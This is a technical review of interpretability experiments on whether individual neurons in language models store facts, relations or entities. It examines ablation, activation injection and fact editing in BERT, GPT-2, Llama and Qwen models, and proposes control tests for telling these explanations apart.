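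The experiment removed neurons in small groups, so the result doesn't show whether recall depended mostly on one neuron or equally on four. It also doesn't show that each group serves only one fact. Facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons, so the group for Ireland's capital probably includes one that also helps the model recall France's. The test compared two ways of choosing neurons for the same fact, so it doesn't show how much removing the group for Ireland's capital impaired recall of "Paris".

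Their example for Ireland's capital has two neurons, both in upper layers. On web text with "Dublin" masked out, the neurons' average activation was 6.36 for a sentence about the capital and largest city of Ireland, but 1.27 for one about the country's most iconic destination. So mentioning Ireland in a sentence where the missing word is "Dublin" is not enough to activate these neurons strongly. But the two sentences with the highest activations both contain the word "capital", so the neurons may respond to that word rather than to the relation.

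Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their write vectors to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing their activations at every token.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 to 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 to 121.6 (+1.1%) |
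| Citizenship | 28.0 to 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 to 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 to 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 to 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 to 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 to 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The damage is clearly uneven, but "erase" is too strong a word. If perplexity refers to the answer, 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.07%, so BERT could barely recall most of these birthplaces even before the neurons were removed. For citizenship, which it recalled better, the typical probability fell only from 3.6% to 2.6%. The averages for other relations may also conceal large damage to a few of them. Work locations and birthplaces are both usually cities, for example, so removing neurons that promote city names would harm recall of both. The table has no comparison with removing 20 random neurons.

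In another experiment, they edited the write vectors of a fact's neurons to replace one answer with another. They subtracted the old answer's word embedding (the vector that stands for the word) and added eight times the new one's. The model dropped its old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%, compared with 4.7% and 0% for random neurons. But the edit itself inserts the new word, so its success doesn't show that the neurons held a fact.

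### Neurons for grammatical number

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and looked for neurons in BERT that contribute to the correct determiner. They found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another neuron for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Neither neuron was found for nouns of the opposite number, so the method had identified one neuron for plural and one for singular.

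When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, the probability of every plural modifier they tested fell, including words they hadn't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". Most singular modifiers became more likely. The probability of "scattered" also fell significantly. That word is more common before plurals, but English allows "scattered rioting" as well as "scattered showers". "Any", "all" and "unified" showed smaller shifts of the same kind. They conclude that the neuron tracks how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

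Another explanation is that the neuron represents the idea of several things, which "scattered" also suggests. The word "every" counts against this, because it refers to many things but takes a singular noun, and in the experiment it behaved like the singular words. But one word is weak evidence. A better test would use many words whose meaning suggests one number, singular or plural, while the words they usually appear with suggest the other.

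Niu and colleagues found that grammar and facts were about equally concentrated in particular neurons, and that both sets of neurons were in the topmost layers. One of their measures takes the attribution scores from $n$ prompts, scales each prompt's list of scores to length 1, and stacks the lists into a matrix whose largest singular value is $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

The measure is 1 if all prompts have the same pattern of scores, in which case $\sigma_1^2 = n$, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. The values for grammatical constructions and factual relations fell in the same range, which suggests that a method that finds "knowledge" neurons will also find neurons for things that are not factual knowledge.

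Suppressing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. Across four sets of sentence pairs, the largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%, and the other three drops were 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need these neurons to choose the right form. It is weaker evidence of how much they contribute, because accuracy can stay near perfect even when the model's preference for the right form weakens.

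Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023) of editing facts through knowledge neurons. The edits changed the answer as intended in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Both extremes came from the same dataset, the lower with GPT-J and the higher with T5-XL.

Niu and colleagues also tested rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites the weights of a whole MLP layer. It nearly always changed the sentence it targeted, but the change often failed to carry over to equivalent sentences. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. They take this as evidence that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words follow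 which, and that the rest of the model determines the final output. The editing results support this only indirectly, because an edit can be superficial even if the knowledge it overwrites was not.

A test on GPT-2 Small gave a more extreme result. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, ranked the neurons in the last layer by integrated gradients and set the top 20 to zero. The correct answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, rising for 17 of the 20 prompts. Eight of the neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts each, even though the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". According to Balogh, these neurons make function words such as "the" more likely, so removing them makes the model favour an answer that attention has already supplied.

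The rise is surprising, because a high positive score should mean that zeroing the neuron lowers the answer's probability. Ranking neurons by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, would explain it, since the list would then include neurons that lower the answer's probability. Interactions between the 20 neurons would also explain it. Balogh tested one layer of one small model and left open whether the same is true of BERT. BERT also fills a single blank, while GPT-2 can continue with "the" and give the answer later.

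### The case for knowledge neurons

Supporters of knowledge neurons can reply that a poor editing method doesn't prove the neurons are the wrong ones. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, edited facts in GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The method of Dai and colleagues scored between 17% and 21%, no better than the unedited models. Pan and colleagues' own method scored between 99.8% and 100%. It ranks neurons by

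$$c_j = a_j\,(u_t \cdot v_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $v_j$ its write vector, and $u_t$ the vector that the model uses to score the answer token $t$. It then trains a change to the write vectors of the selected neurons.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the training. When Pan and colleagues applied the same training to randomly chosen neurons, success was 85.6% in GPT-J, 98.9% in Llama 2 and 100% in Llama 3. Choosing the right neurons mattered more when the question used another name for the subject, with success of about 90% compared with 61% to 79% for random neurons. But on facts that should follow logically from the edit, the edited models scored less than three percentage points above the unedited ones. The method also selects neurons because they promote the answer's tokens. For a fact whose answer was "India", the top neurons promoted words such as "Delhi",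 "Mumbai" and "Indian". The reply therefore addresses the objection based on low editing scores, but it doesn't show that the neurons hold facts.

A better reply uses questions that combine two facts. To answer "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", a model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs the company. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, identified each fact's neurons using several wordings of a question about that fact alone. They then zeroed these neurons while the model answered the combined question. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

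| Neurons set to zero | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact's | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| Second fact's | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| Both facts' | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Random, as many as for both facts | 9% | 26% | 4% |

The neurons clearly matter for wordings other than the one used to find them, which would be hard to explain if they only completed familiar phrases. The result for the second fact is ambiguous, because "Mary Barra" answers both the simple question and the combined one, and a neuron that merely promotes her name would affect both. The result for the first fact is more informative, because its answer, "General Motors", doesn't appear in the final reply, yet removing its neurons still broke about a third of the answers. In Llama 2, this is only modestly more than removing random neurons broke.

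Amplifying both facts' neurons also corrected 31% to 38% of the combined questions that the models had got wrong, compared with 1% to 18% for random neurons. The experiment didn't include a comparison with knowledge neurons for other facts, so it doesn't show whether removing the selected neurons would impair answers to questions about companies and their leaders in general.

Results across languages are also evidence against the view that these neurons are tied only to particular words. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) reports that earlier researchers found neurons tied to the same fact in several languages. A neuron tied only to the English phrase "the capital of" should not matter when the question is in Chinese.

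### Neurons for a whole relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether some neurons serve a relation regardless of the entity. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, they studied 12 relations, including a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and used the rest to rank neurons by how well their average activation over a prompt distinguished that relation from the other 11. They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero and asked the model about the 50 held-out facts, whose subjects had not appeared in the facts used for ranking.

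They define "neuron" differently from this account, counting a gated neuron's two readings separately and including each coordinate of the MLP block's summed output. This gives 835,584 units in the smaller model. Zeroing either reading silences the neuron, but zeroing an output coordinate removes a small part of every neuron's contribution in that block.

Zeroing the neurons tied to a relation notably lowered accuracy on the held-out questions for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons changed little. In the larger model, accuracy on which country a landmark is in fell to zero. The number of neurons that had to be removed to lower accuracy varied greatly between relations. In the smaller model, removing just 50 cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were removed.

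The models usually lost a fact only when many neurons were removed at once. Liu and colleagues looked at 103 questions that the smaller model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. Removing only the extra 2,000 made the model fail on 25 of them. The model could answer the other 78 with either group removed alone, probably because some neurons can compensate for others. Facts that the models still recalled after losing all 3,000 neurons also tended to be more common in a large public collection of text, although the difference was statistically significant only for the larger model.

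Other relations suffered too. In both models:

- Removing the units for a person's sport greatly reduced accuracy on their playing position, but the reverse did not happen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position.
- Removing the units for fathers reduced accuracy on mothers. In the smaller model the two groups shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, but the questions were also largely about the same people.
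- Removing the units for constellations reduced accuracy on the continents of landmarks, perhaps because both involve location.

Some ablations instead improved accuracy on other relations. In the smaller model, removing the units for five of the other 11 relations raised accuracy on mothers. Removing the units for landmarks' countries improved accuracy on their continents in the smaller model but reduced it in the larger one. The effect on other relations therefore depends on the model as well as on how similar the relations are.

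Liu and colleagues attribute the loss on held-out questions to the relation because the two sets of questions share no entities. But their design only rules out shared subjects, so the two sets can still share answers. There are at most seven continents, so nearly every answer in the held-out questions about continents must also be an answer in the search set. Removing units that promote the names of continents would therefore produce the same loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer distinct answers may depend on fewer units, which fits this explanation.

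The wording was also similar in both sets, so a unit could have qualified by responding to the word "CEO". The best evidence against this comes from a test in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, where removing the units found with English questions also lowered accuracy on most relations. One exception was in the larger model, where removing the units for landmarks' countries wiped out the English answers but not the German ones.

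### When the neurons change with the wording

If a group of neurons holds a fact, every way of asking for the fact should lead to roughly the same group. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact they found one set of neurons per wording and computed

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

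Facts that scored below a threshold counted as inconsistent. In Llama 3, the same 77% of facts were inconsistent under three localization methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 and 42% in GPT-2. Inconsistent facts in Llama 3 scored about 0.03 on average, and consistent ones scored only 0.16 to 0.19.

The scores are noisy, so the lists can differ even if the model uses the same neurons. *One Mind, Many Tongues* also warns that searching with a single wording may locate the wrong neurons, because models answer some wordings much better than others. A stronger test is to find the neurons with one wording, remove them, and then ask the question with another wording. Chen and colleagues did this by setting the neurons' weights to zero.

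| Facts in Llama 3 8B | Neurons removed | Erasure on original wording | Erasure on other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

Higher scores are better in the middle three columns, and the score for unrelated questions measures how well the model could still answer them. For inconsistent facts, removing the neurons tied to one wording had almost no effect on the model's answers to the other wordings. Someone who tested only the original wording would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the fact, when it had lost only one way of recalling it.

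The effect of removing the neurons for all wordings together did carry over, but the removal also doubled perplexity and sharply lowered the score for unrelated questions. The combined set is much larger, so part of this damage may come from the number of neurons removed. The table has no random set of the same size to test this.

Chen and colleagues argue that attention selects which neurons to use for a particular question. When they suppressed the attention scores that mattered most to a question, the knowledge neurons for that question became less active, while the neurons for other wordings hardly changed. They conclude that knowledge neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact.

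This may be an overstatement. When Chen and colleagues instead chose neurons whose scores were high and varied little between wordings, erasure on other wordings reached 0.30 for inconsistent facts, and perplexity rose by only 9%. Some neurons do seem to serve several wordings of the same fact. However, they appear to have tested these neurons on the same wordings they used to choose them, so the erasure figure may be too high.

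### Fact, relation, answer word or co-occurrence

If removing a neuron makes the model fail on "The capital of Ireland is", the neuron might help recall only that fact, or it might help recall capitals in general. It might also promote the word "Dublin" whatever the question, or whenever "Ireland" is nearby. These four explanations imply different results on other questions.

| Question and correct answer | Fact | Relation | Answer word | Co-occurrence |
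|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Ireland is (Dublin) | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The capital of Kenya is (Nairobi) | survives | fails | survives | survives |
| James Joyce was born in (Dublin) | survives | survives | fails | survives |
| Ireland's oldest university is in (Dublin) | survives | survives | fails | fails |

Three extra questions are enough to separate all six pairs:

- **Relation from fact, answer word or co-occurrence:** ask about Kenya. Only a neuron for the relation should matter.
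- **Answer word from fact or co-occurrence:** ask about Joyce. Only a neuron for the answer word should matter.
- **Fact from co-occurrence:** ask about the university. A neuron for the fact should not matter, but one for the co-occurrence should.

Each question needs several versions, and the earlier advice about matching confidence and comparing log-odds applies here too.

A neuron that seems to serve the relation may only promote the names of capital cities. Asking for Kenya's largest city, which is also Nairobi, tests for this. If ablating the neuron makes the model fail on that question too, the neuron probably promotes capitals' names in general. Recall can also rely on "Dublin" co-occurring with the word "capital" rather than with "Ireland". Asking where Ireland is governed from avoids the word "capital", and asking in another language avoids all the English words.

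None of the experiments on facts included the full set of tests. Pan and colleagues' neurons are the clearest case of answer-word neurons, because the method selects for such neurons. The plural neuron also promotes a class of words. Liu and colleagues' units could be tied to either a relation or its typical answers. Dai and colleagues' neurons had low activation on the sentence about an iconic destination, which is evidence against simple co-occurrence, but that measurement didn't involve removing any neurons. The small overlap between the neurons for facts with different relations is weak evidence about answer words, since two such facts seldom have the same answer.

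A group can also contain different kinds of neuron. The two neurons for Ireland's capital might include one that helps with all capitals and one that promotes "Dublin". Zeroing both would damage recall about Kenya and Joyce, a pattern that fits none of the four columns. Zeroing them one at a time would show that their effects differ.

The two questions that fail, out of these four, are both about Ireland, so the pattern fits both co-occurrence and an entity cell of the kind Yona and colleagues describe. Asking for Ireland's currency would distinguish the two explanations. Removing an entity cell should also stop the model from answering "the euro", while removing only a link between "Ireland" and "Dublin" should not.

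## Removing a neuron tied to one person or place

Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells in seven models and found their best evidence in Qwen2.5-7B.

### One neuron per name

They took 200 entities from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works of differing popularity. The entities are 48 people, 82 locations, 6 organizations and 64 others, many of them titles of films and series. For each entity, they ranked the MLP neurons by stability score, which is high when a neuron responds strongly and steadily at the last token of the name, and kept the top one. In Qwen2.5-7B, 198 of these neurons are in layers 0 to 5. The other two, in layers 22 and 27, are for *Power* and *Saw*, whose names are also ordinary words.

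Barack Obama's top neuron is number 10,941 in layer 2 (L2-N10941). Yona and colleagues lowered the multiplier on this neuron's activation from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. This produced their best-known case of entity-specific amnesia, with a retention of 0.123 for Obama and 0.996 for Donald Trump.

The result doesn't show whether the model needs the neuron to recall Obama, because the −3 setting reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it, and Trump's name probably hardly activates the neuron.

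Setting the neuron to zero would test whether the model needs it, and the sweep already comes close to doing this. Its 20 evenly spaced values from 1 to −3 include one within about 0.05 of zero. Yona and colleagues emphasise the result at −3, but listing the retention near zero for all 200 entities would show how many of these neurons the model needs. I would find that list more useful than any single curve.

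### The 131 cells that passed

Yona and colleagues marked 131 of the 200 neurons as trustworthy: 26 of 48 for people, 56 of 82 for locations, 4 of 6 for organizations and 45 of 64 for the rest. They based the label on automated checks, including whether the neuron was in an early layer, whether recall fell under negative scaling, and whether the model avoided collapse.

Because of the layer requirement, 131 is not purely a count of successful ablations. *Power* and *Saw* presumably failed only because of the layer their neurons are in. The failures in layer 0 are harder to explain. All sixteen entities whose top neuron is there failed, including George W. Bush and Washington, D.C. In layers 1 to 5, 131 of 182 (72%) passed, so chance is very unlikely to explain all sixteen failures. Either the checks exclude layer 0, or reversing a neuron that early affects the model differently. Yet Yona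 and colleagues' main example in Qwen3-8B is a London neuron in layer 0.

A neuron could also pass the ablation test when the model didn't know the answers. Yona and colleagues later asked two questions about each of the 131 entities, using the entity's real name. The first token of the right answer was among the model's top five predictions for only 109 of the 262 questions. Even if each of those 109 questions was about a different entity, the model could answer neither question for 22 entities by this lenient standard. If the ablation test used the same questions, the neurons for at least those 22 entities passed even though the model recalled little before ablation. Retention can still fall in such cases because it is computed from log-probabilities, and the right answer may go from unlikely to very unlikely. However, the ablation prompts were worded differently, which may have made them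 easier for the model.

The description of the checks mentions neither a set of control entities for each neuron nor a comparison with random neurons. The second would be easy to add by scaling a few hundred other neurons by −3 and counting how many pass the same checks. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) includes a comparison with random neurons, in models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing groups of neurons that responded to one language or one culture raised perplexity mainly on text from that language or culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. That result can't replace the missing control because it comes from setting whole groups of neurons to zero, not from scaling single neurons by −3.

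### Supplying the neuron without the name

The injection test gives stronger evidence. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with the letter X, so that the model had no way to know who the question was about. In the layer of the entity's top neuron, they set the activations at X to their averages over many entities. Then they changed the top neuron alone, to

$$a_j = m_j + \alpha\,(v_j - m_j)$$

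where $m_j$ is the neuron's average over entities and $v_j$ is its activation for the entity in question. They tried nine values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 200 and kept the best for each entity. Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 and reaches 10 for Obama. Then $\alpha = 1$ gives it the natural value of 10, $\alpha = 2$ gives 19.5, and $\alpha = 200$ gives about 1,900, which no ordinary text would produce.

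The success rate was 63.3% (69 of 109 questions) for the right neuron and 1.8% (2 of 109) for another entity's neuron. The 109 questions are those that the model could answer with the real name.

Choosing the best of nine strengths raises the first figure, but not enough to explain the gap. Even if the wrong neurons had been tried at only one strength each, with a 1.8% chance of success, nine tries could have raised their rate to 16% at most. A direction in the residual stream that makes the model treat an anonymous X as Obama must carry a good deal of information about which entity is meant.

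The injected neuron depends on the averaged activations around it to do this. Those activations resemble a generic entity, and the neuron then selects a specific one. This result doesn't show whether the neuron would also work on an unmodified X, which would be a harder test.

Yona and colleagues also scored whole entities by relative probability, which is the answer's probability after injection divided by its probability with the real name. To pass, an entity had to score at least 0.30 and beat both the uninjected X and the wrong neuron by at least 0.05. Of the 131 entities, 74 passed with a single neuron and 75 with the top five. The 0.30 threshold is lenient for entities that the model barely knows. If the real name gives the right answer a probability of 2%, a probability of only 0.6% after injection is enough to meet it.

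### Other models

The pattern persists in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, where nearly every entity keeps the same top neuron and 123 cells passed the ablation checks. Qwen3-8B also has its top neurons in early layers, but the effects are weaker and less consistent. The results differ in other model families.

| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Of these, passed injection | Same top neuron for other forms of a name |
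|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) | tested on individual names |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (13%) | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) | 40% |

The second column may understate the results for the other families, whose top neurons tend to lie in later layers. If Yona and colleagues applied the same early-layer requirement to those families, some neurons failed because of their layer rather than their function.

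OLMo gave unusual results. Far fewer of its neurons passed the ablation checks than in Qwen2.5-7B, though those that did were at least as likely to pass the injection test. But when Yona and colleagues scaled a neuron negatively in OLMo, recall about the control entity also fell. A neuron can evidently push an empty placeholder towards the right entity and still impair recall about other entities when reversed. The researchers suggest that OLMo's neurons play a broader or less selective part in retrieval.

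The results in the last column show little relation to those in the others. Llama-3.1-8B kept the same top neuron more often than the other models when the spelling, abbreviation or script changed, but it did badly on injection. The percentages rest on about ten attempts for each kind of change, so the differences between models may be noise. Even so, the results give no reason to think that a neuron that responds to a name across different spellings will also control recall.

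### Passing ablation and failing injection

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 35 of the 40 neurons that passed the ablation test failed the injection test. The explanation that most weakens the ablation result is that these neurons never encoded the entity's identity, and the large change to their activations at −3 disrupted recall by itself.

Such a neuron may instead be one of several that recall needs together. Restoring one of them, or even five in the same layer, would then not restore recall while the rest are missing. This is more likely for neurons in deeper layers. With an injection at layer 10, for example, the earlier layers have already processed an X and added none of what they would have added for "Obama".

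The two explanations predict different results in two tests that need little compute. Zeroing the neuron should damage recall if the model needs it, and may do nothing if only the push was harmful. The researcher could also copy the activations of all the neurons in that layer from the real name to the X. If recall returns, the layer carries enough information and the single neuron was only part of it. If recall doesn't return, the activations were copied too late or to the wrong place, and the result isn't evidence about the neuron either way.

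Independent evidence suggests that Llama handles places with several overlapping neurons. Arora and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answers when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a notable influence on the answer, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. The group for Dallas has two neurons. One responds primarily to Houston, according to an automatic description, and the other responds to various places in Texas. In the Qwen2.5-7B list, by contrast, Dallas, Houston and Texas each have their own neuron, and all three passed the ablation checks.

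The neuron descriptions are machine-written summaries, so the "Houston" neuron may respond to Dallas more than its label suggests. The effects were nevertheless specific. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the two neurons for Texas, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. They chose one strength for each group of neurons from a range of −4 to 4, so this result too may come from reversing the neurons' activations rather than removing them.

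One neuron not tied to any particular place had a large effect by itself. It responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice the normal value on 50 such questions, and could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. In this model, at least, the neuron for the relation seems easier to isolate than the neuron for the place.

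### One neuron and many facts

A neuron that gives access to an entity should affect recall of every fact about it, and two questions per entity test this only weakly. In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested a similar idea more directly, in a different model. They found nine facts the model knew about the basketball player Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", they set each neuron in layers 2 to 6 to its average value, one at a time, and recorded how much the log-probability of each correct answer changed. If some neurons represented Jordan himself, the neurons that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the other eight.

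The effects of ablating individual neurons on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The team also inspected scatter plots, where a single neuron with a large effect on all nine facts would have stood out.

This is good evidence against an entity cell for Michael Jordan in that model. It doesn't refute the findings in Qwen2.5-7B, because the models differ and replacing an activation with its average is a much smaller change than reversing and tripling it. The test would be easy to repeat on Qwen2.5-7B. Obama is a suitable subject, since Yona and colleagues already used prompts about his wife, birthplace, party, presidency, daughters, vice president and book in a separate editing experiment. That experiment shows little about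 the single neuron, because it changed the model's answer about his wife's name by training a whole vector to add at his name.

The Google DeepMind team did find one neuron with a clear meaning, which was baseball. Given one baseball player and one other athlete, the neuron responded more strongly to the baseball player 89.3% of the time. Setting it to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. If a test used Babe Ruth as the target and Michael Jordan as the control, a baseball neuron could easily be mistaken for Ruth's entity cell. On Wikipedia text, the neuron also responded to the first word of the heading "External Links", so it was not purely a baseball neuron.

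### Does the neuron track the entity or the last word?

Yona and colleagues interpret these neurons as representing a person or thing regardless of how its name is written. Their evidence is that the top neuron often stays the same when the wording or spelling changes. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" had L2-N10941 as their top neuron. The acronym "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a top neuron, and "Paris" kept the same one across several scripts.

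In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues separate two problems a model must solve: one entity can have several names (variability), and several entities can share one name (ambiguity). The tests with misspellings, acronyms and scripts test only variability. To represent an identity, a neuron must also distinguish between entities with the same name. A neuron that represented the word "Paris" in any script would pass the script test, but it would also respond to any other Paris.

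The published list of neurons happens to include four pairs of names with the same last word, which makes it a small test of whether ambiguous names have separate neurons. Three of the pairs share a top neuron, and only Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. No two names in the list with different last words share a neuron, and with half a million neurons available, the three matches are not a coincidence.

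Japan and the Empire of Japan are weak evidence against entity-specific amnesia, because the two names refer to much the same country. Madrid is stronger evidence, because the same neuron, L2-N10473, passed the ablation checks for both the city and the football club Atlético de Madrid. By the study's own criteria, suppressing that neuron damages recall about two entities, not one. The neuron found for Troy passed the checks for the city but failed them for Helen of Troy. The search for Helen's neuron seems to have found one for a word in her name, and the model seems to rely mostly on something else to recall facts about her.

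The reverse case of "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" supports the same conclusion. The two names refer to largely the same figure but have different neurons, both of which passed. Because the search uses activations at the last token, the second neuron may well respond to "Islam".

More than half of the 200 names, including 76 of the 131 that passed, are a single word, so they can't help show whether the last word or the whole name matters.

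Neurons that respond to particular words are common. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes "token detectors", which respond to between one and five tokens regardless of the preceding text. A token detector activates at least 95% of the times that one of its tokens appears, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. A model with 66 billion parameters had 5,351 of them, and the largest models already had many in the first layer. L2-N11955, the neuron for the FBI, probably isn't a token detector, because "FBI" and "Investigation" are unrelated as tokens. For the neuron to respond to both, the words before "Investigation" must already have influenced the vector at that position by layer 2.

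Models often receive a word in pieces and have to put it together. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) describes how this can happen. Busigin and Pinter artificially split common English words, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", and compared the vector at the last piece with the one for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, most of the assembly begins in layer 1, where attention carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one and the MLP block combines that signal with the piece already present. To test this, they paired words with the same last piece, such as "poor", which the model reassembles well, and "error", which it doesn't. When they copied the layer's attention output from the first word to the second, the second word's final vector moved 53% of the way to the first word's normal result.

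Among twelve models, those that use rotary position encoding, as the Qwen models do, finished combining the pieces of a name into one unit within one to five layers. The entity cells of Qwen2.5-7B are in almost exactly those layers, so they may help combine the pieces before the model retrieves any facts.

The same study suggests why "Atlético de Madrid" could end up with the neuron for Madrid. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the copying with pairs of separate words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words under the same measure. Early attention evidently carries much less information between words that don't form a unit. If the model doesn't treat the club's name as a unit by layer 2, the vector at its last word will still mostly represent the city.

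A reasonable guess is that each neuron responds to a familiar word or fixed phrase once the early layers have put it together. "New Mexico" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" would be such phrases, while "Helen of Troy" would not, or not yet. The neuron for New Mexico is in layer 4 and the one for Mexico is in layer 1, which fits this guess. It remains a guess because Busigin and Pinter studied ordinary words, not proper names, and the list has only a handful of relevant cases.

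### Tests that would settle it

The most direct test uses people who share a surname. Google DeepMind's team used a simple measure for this purpose, which they call the non-linear excess. Let $A$ mean that the first name is "Barack" and $B$ that the last name is "Obama", and let $E$ be the neuron's average activation in each case:

$$\text{excess} = E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

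The measure is zero if the two words contribute independently and positive if the neuron needs them together. Here are invented activations for two ideal neurons:

| Name | Neuron for the person | Neuron for the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 10 | 10 |
| Michelle Obama | 0 | 10 |
| Barack Smith | 0 | 0 |
| Michelle Smith | 0 | 0 |
| Excess | 10 | 0 |

A high excess rules out a neuron that responds only to the last word of the name, but it doesn't show that the neuron represents the person, because a neuron for the phrase "Barack Obama" would give the same result.

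Namesakes with identical spelling are a harder test, but the prompt has to show which one is meant before the name appears. A model processes text from left to right, so at "Paris" in "Paris Hilton" it has not yet reached "Hilton", and even a perfect identity neuron for the city might respond. "The Trojan prince Paris" avoids this problem. If L1-N231 responds to the prince as strongly as to the French capital, it represents a word. The film titles in the list provide many more cases, because names such as *Cars*, *Frozen* and *Up* are also common words in text unrelated to films.

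A prompt can also refer to Obama without naming him, as in "the 44th president of the United States." If L2-N10941 is inactive throughout that phrase and the model still gives his wife's name, the neuron is part of the route from his name to the facts about him, and the model can recall those facts without it. This test only requires reading the activation, because scaling an inactive neuron would not change it. I expect the neuron to be inactive, since layer 2 is very early for a model to have worked out who the 44th president was.

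The ablation controls should include names that end in the same word, such as Real Madrid for L2-N10473 and Michelle Obama for L2-N10941. If ablating L2-N10941 makes the model fail questions about Michelle Obama's birthplace as well as Barack Obama's, the recall loss applies to the surname rather than to one person. If the model still answers the questions about her correctly, even though the neuron is just as active at her name, that is much stronger evidence that the neuron is specific to one person than the model's intact recall of facts about Trump.

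## Neurons whose removal damages everything

Removing some parts of a language model, unlike removing an entity cell, leaves the model unable to write sensible text about anything. It then also fails to name the capital of Ireland, so a test of that fact alone would record a loss of recall. Other ablations do mild damage everywhere or change only the model's confidence, and these effects are harder to distinguish from the loss of a specific fact.

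### A handful of units

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of units whose removal ruins a model's predictions. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage, repeated this 100 times, and ranked the units by how much their activations changed on average. They then set units to zero in that order, adding one at a time, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 units.

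| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 to 101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 9.75 to 96,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 to 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹ |

A model that gave each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. After the ablation, Gemma-7B does much worse than this uniform guessing because it predicts wrong tokens with probability close to 1.

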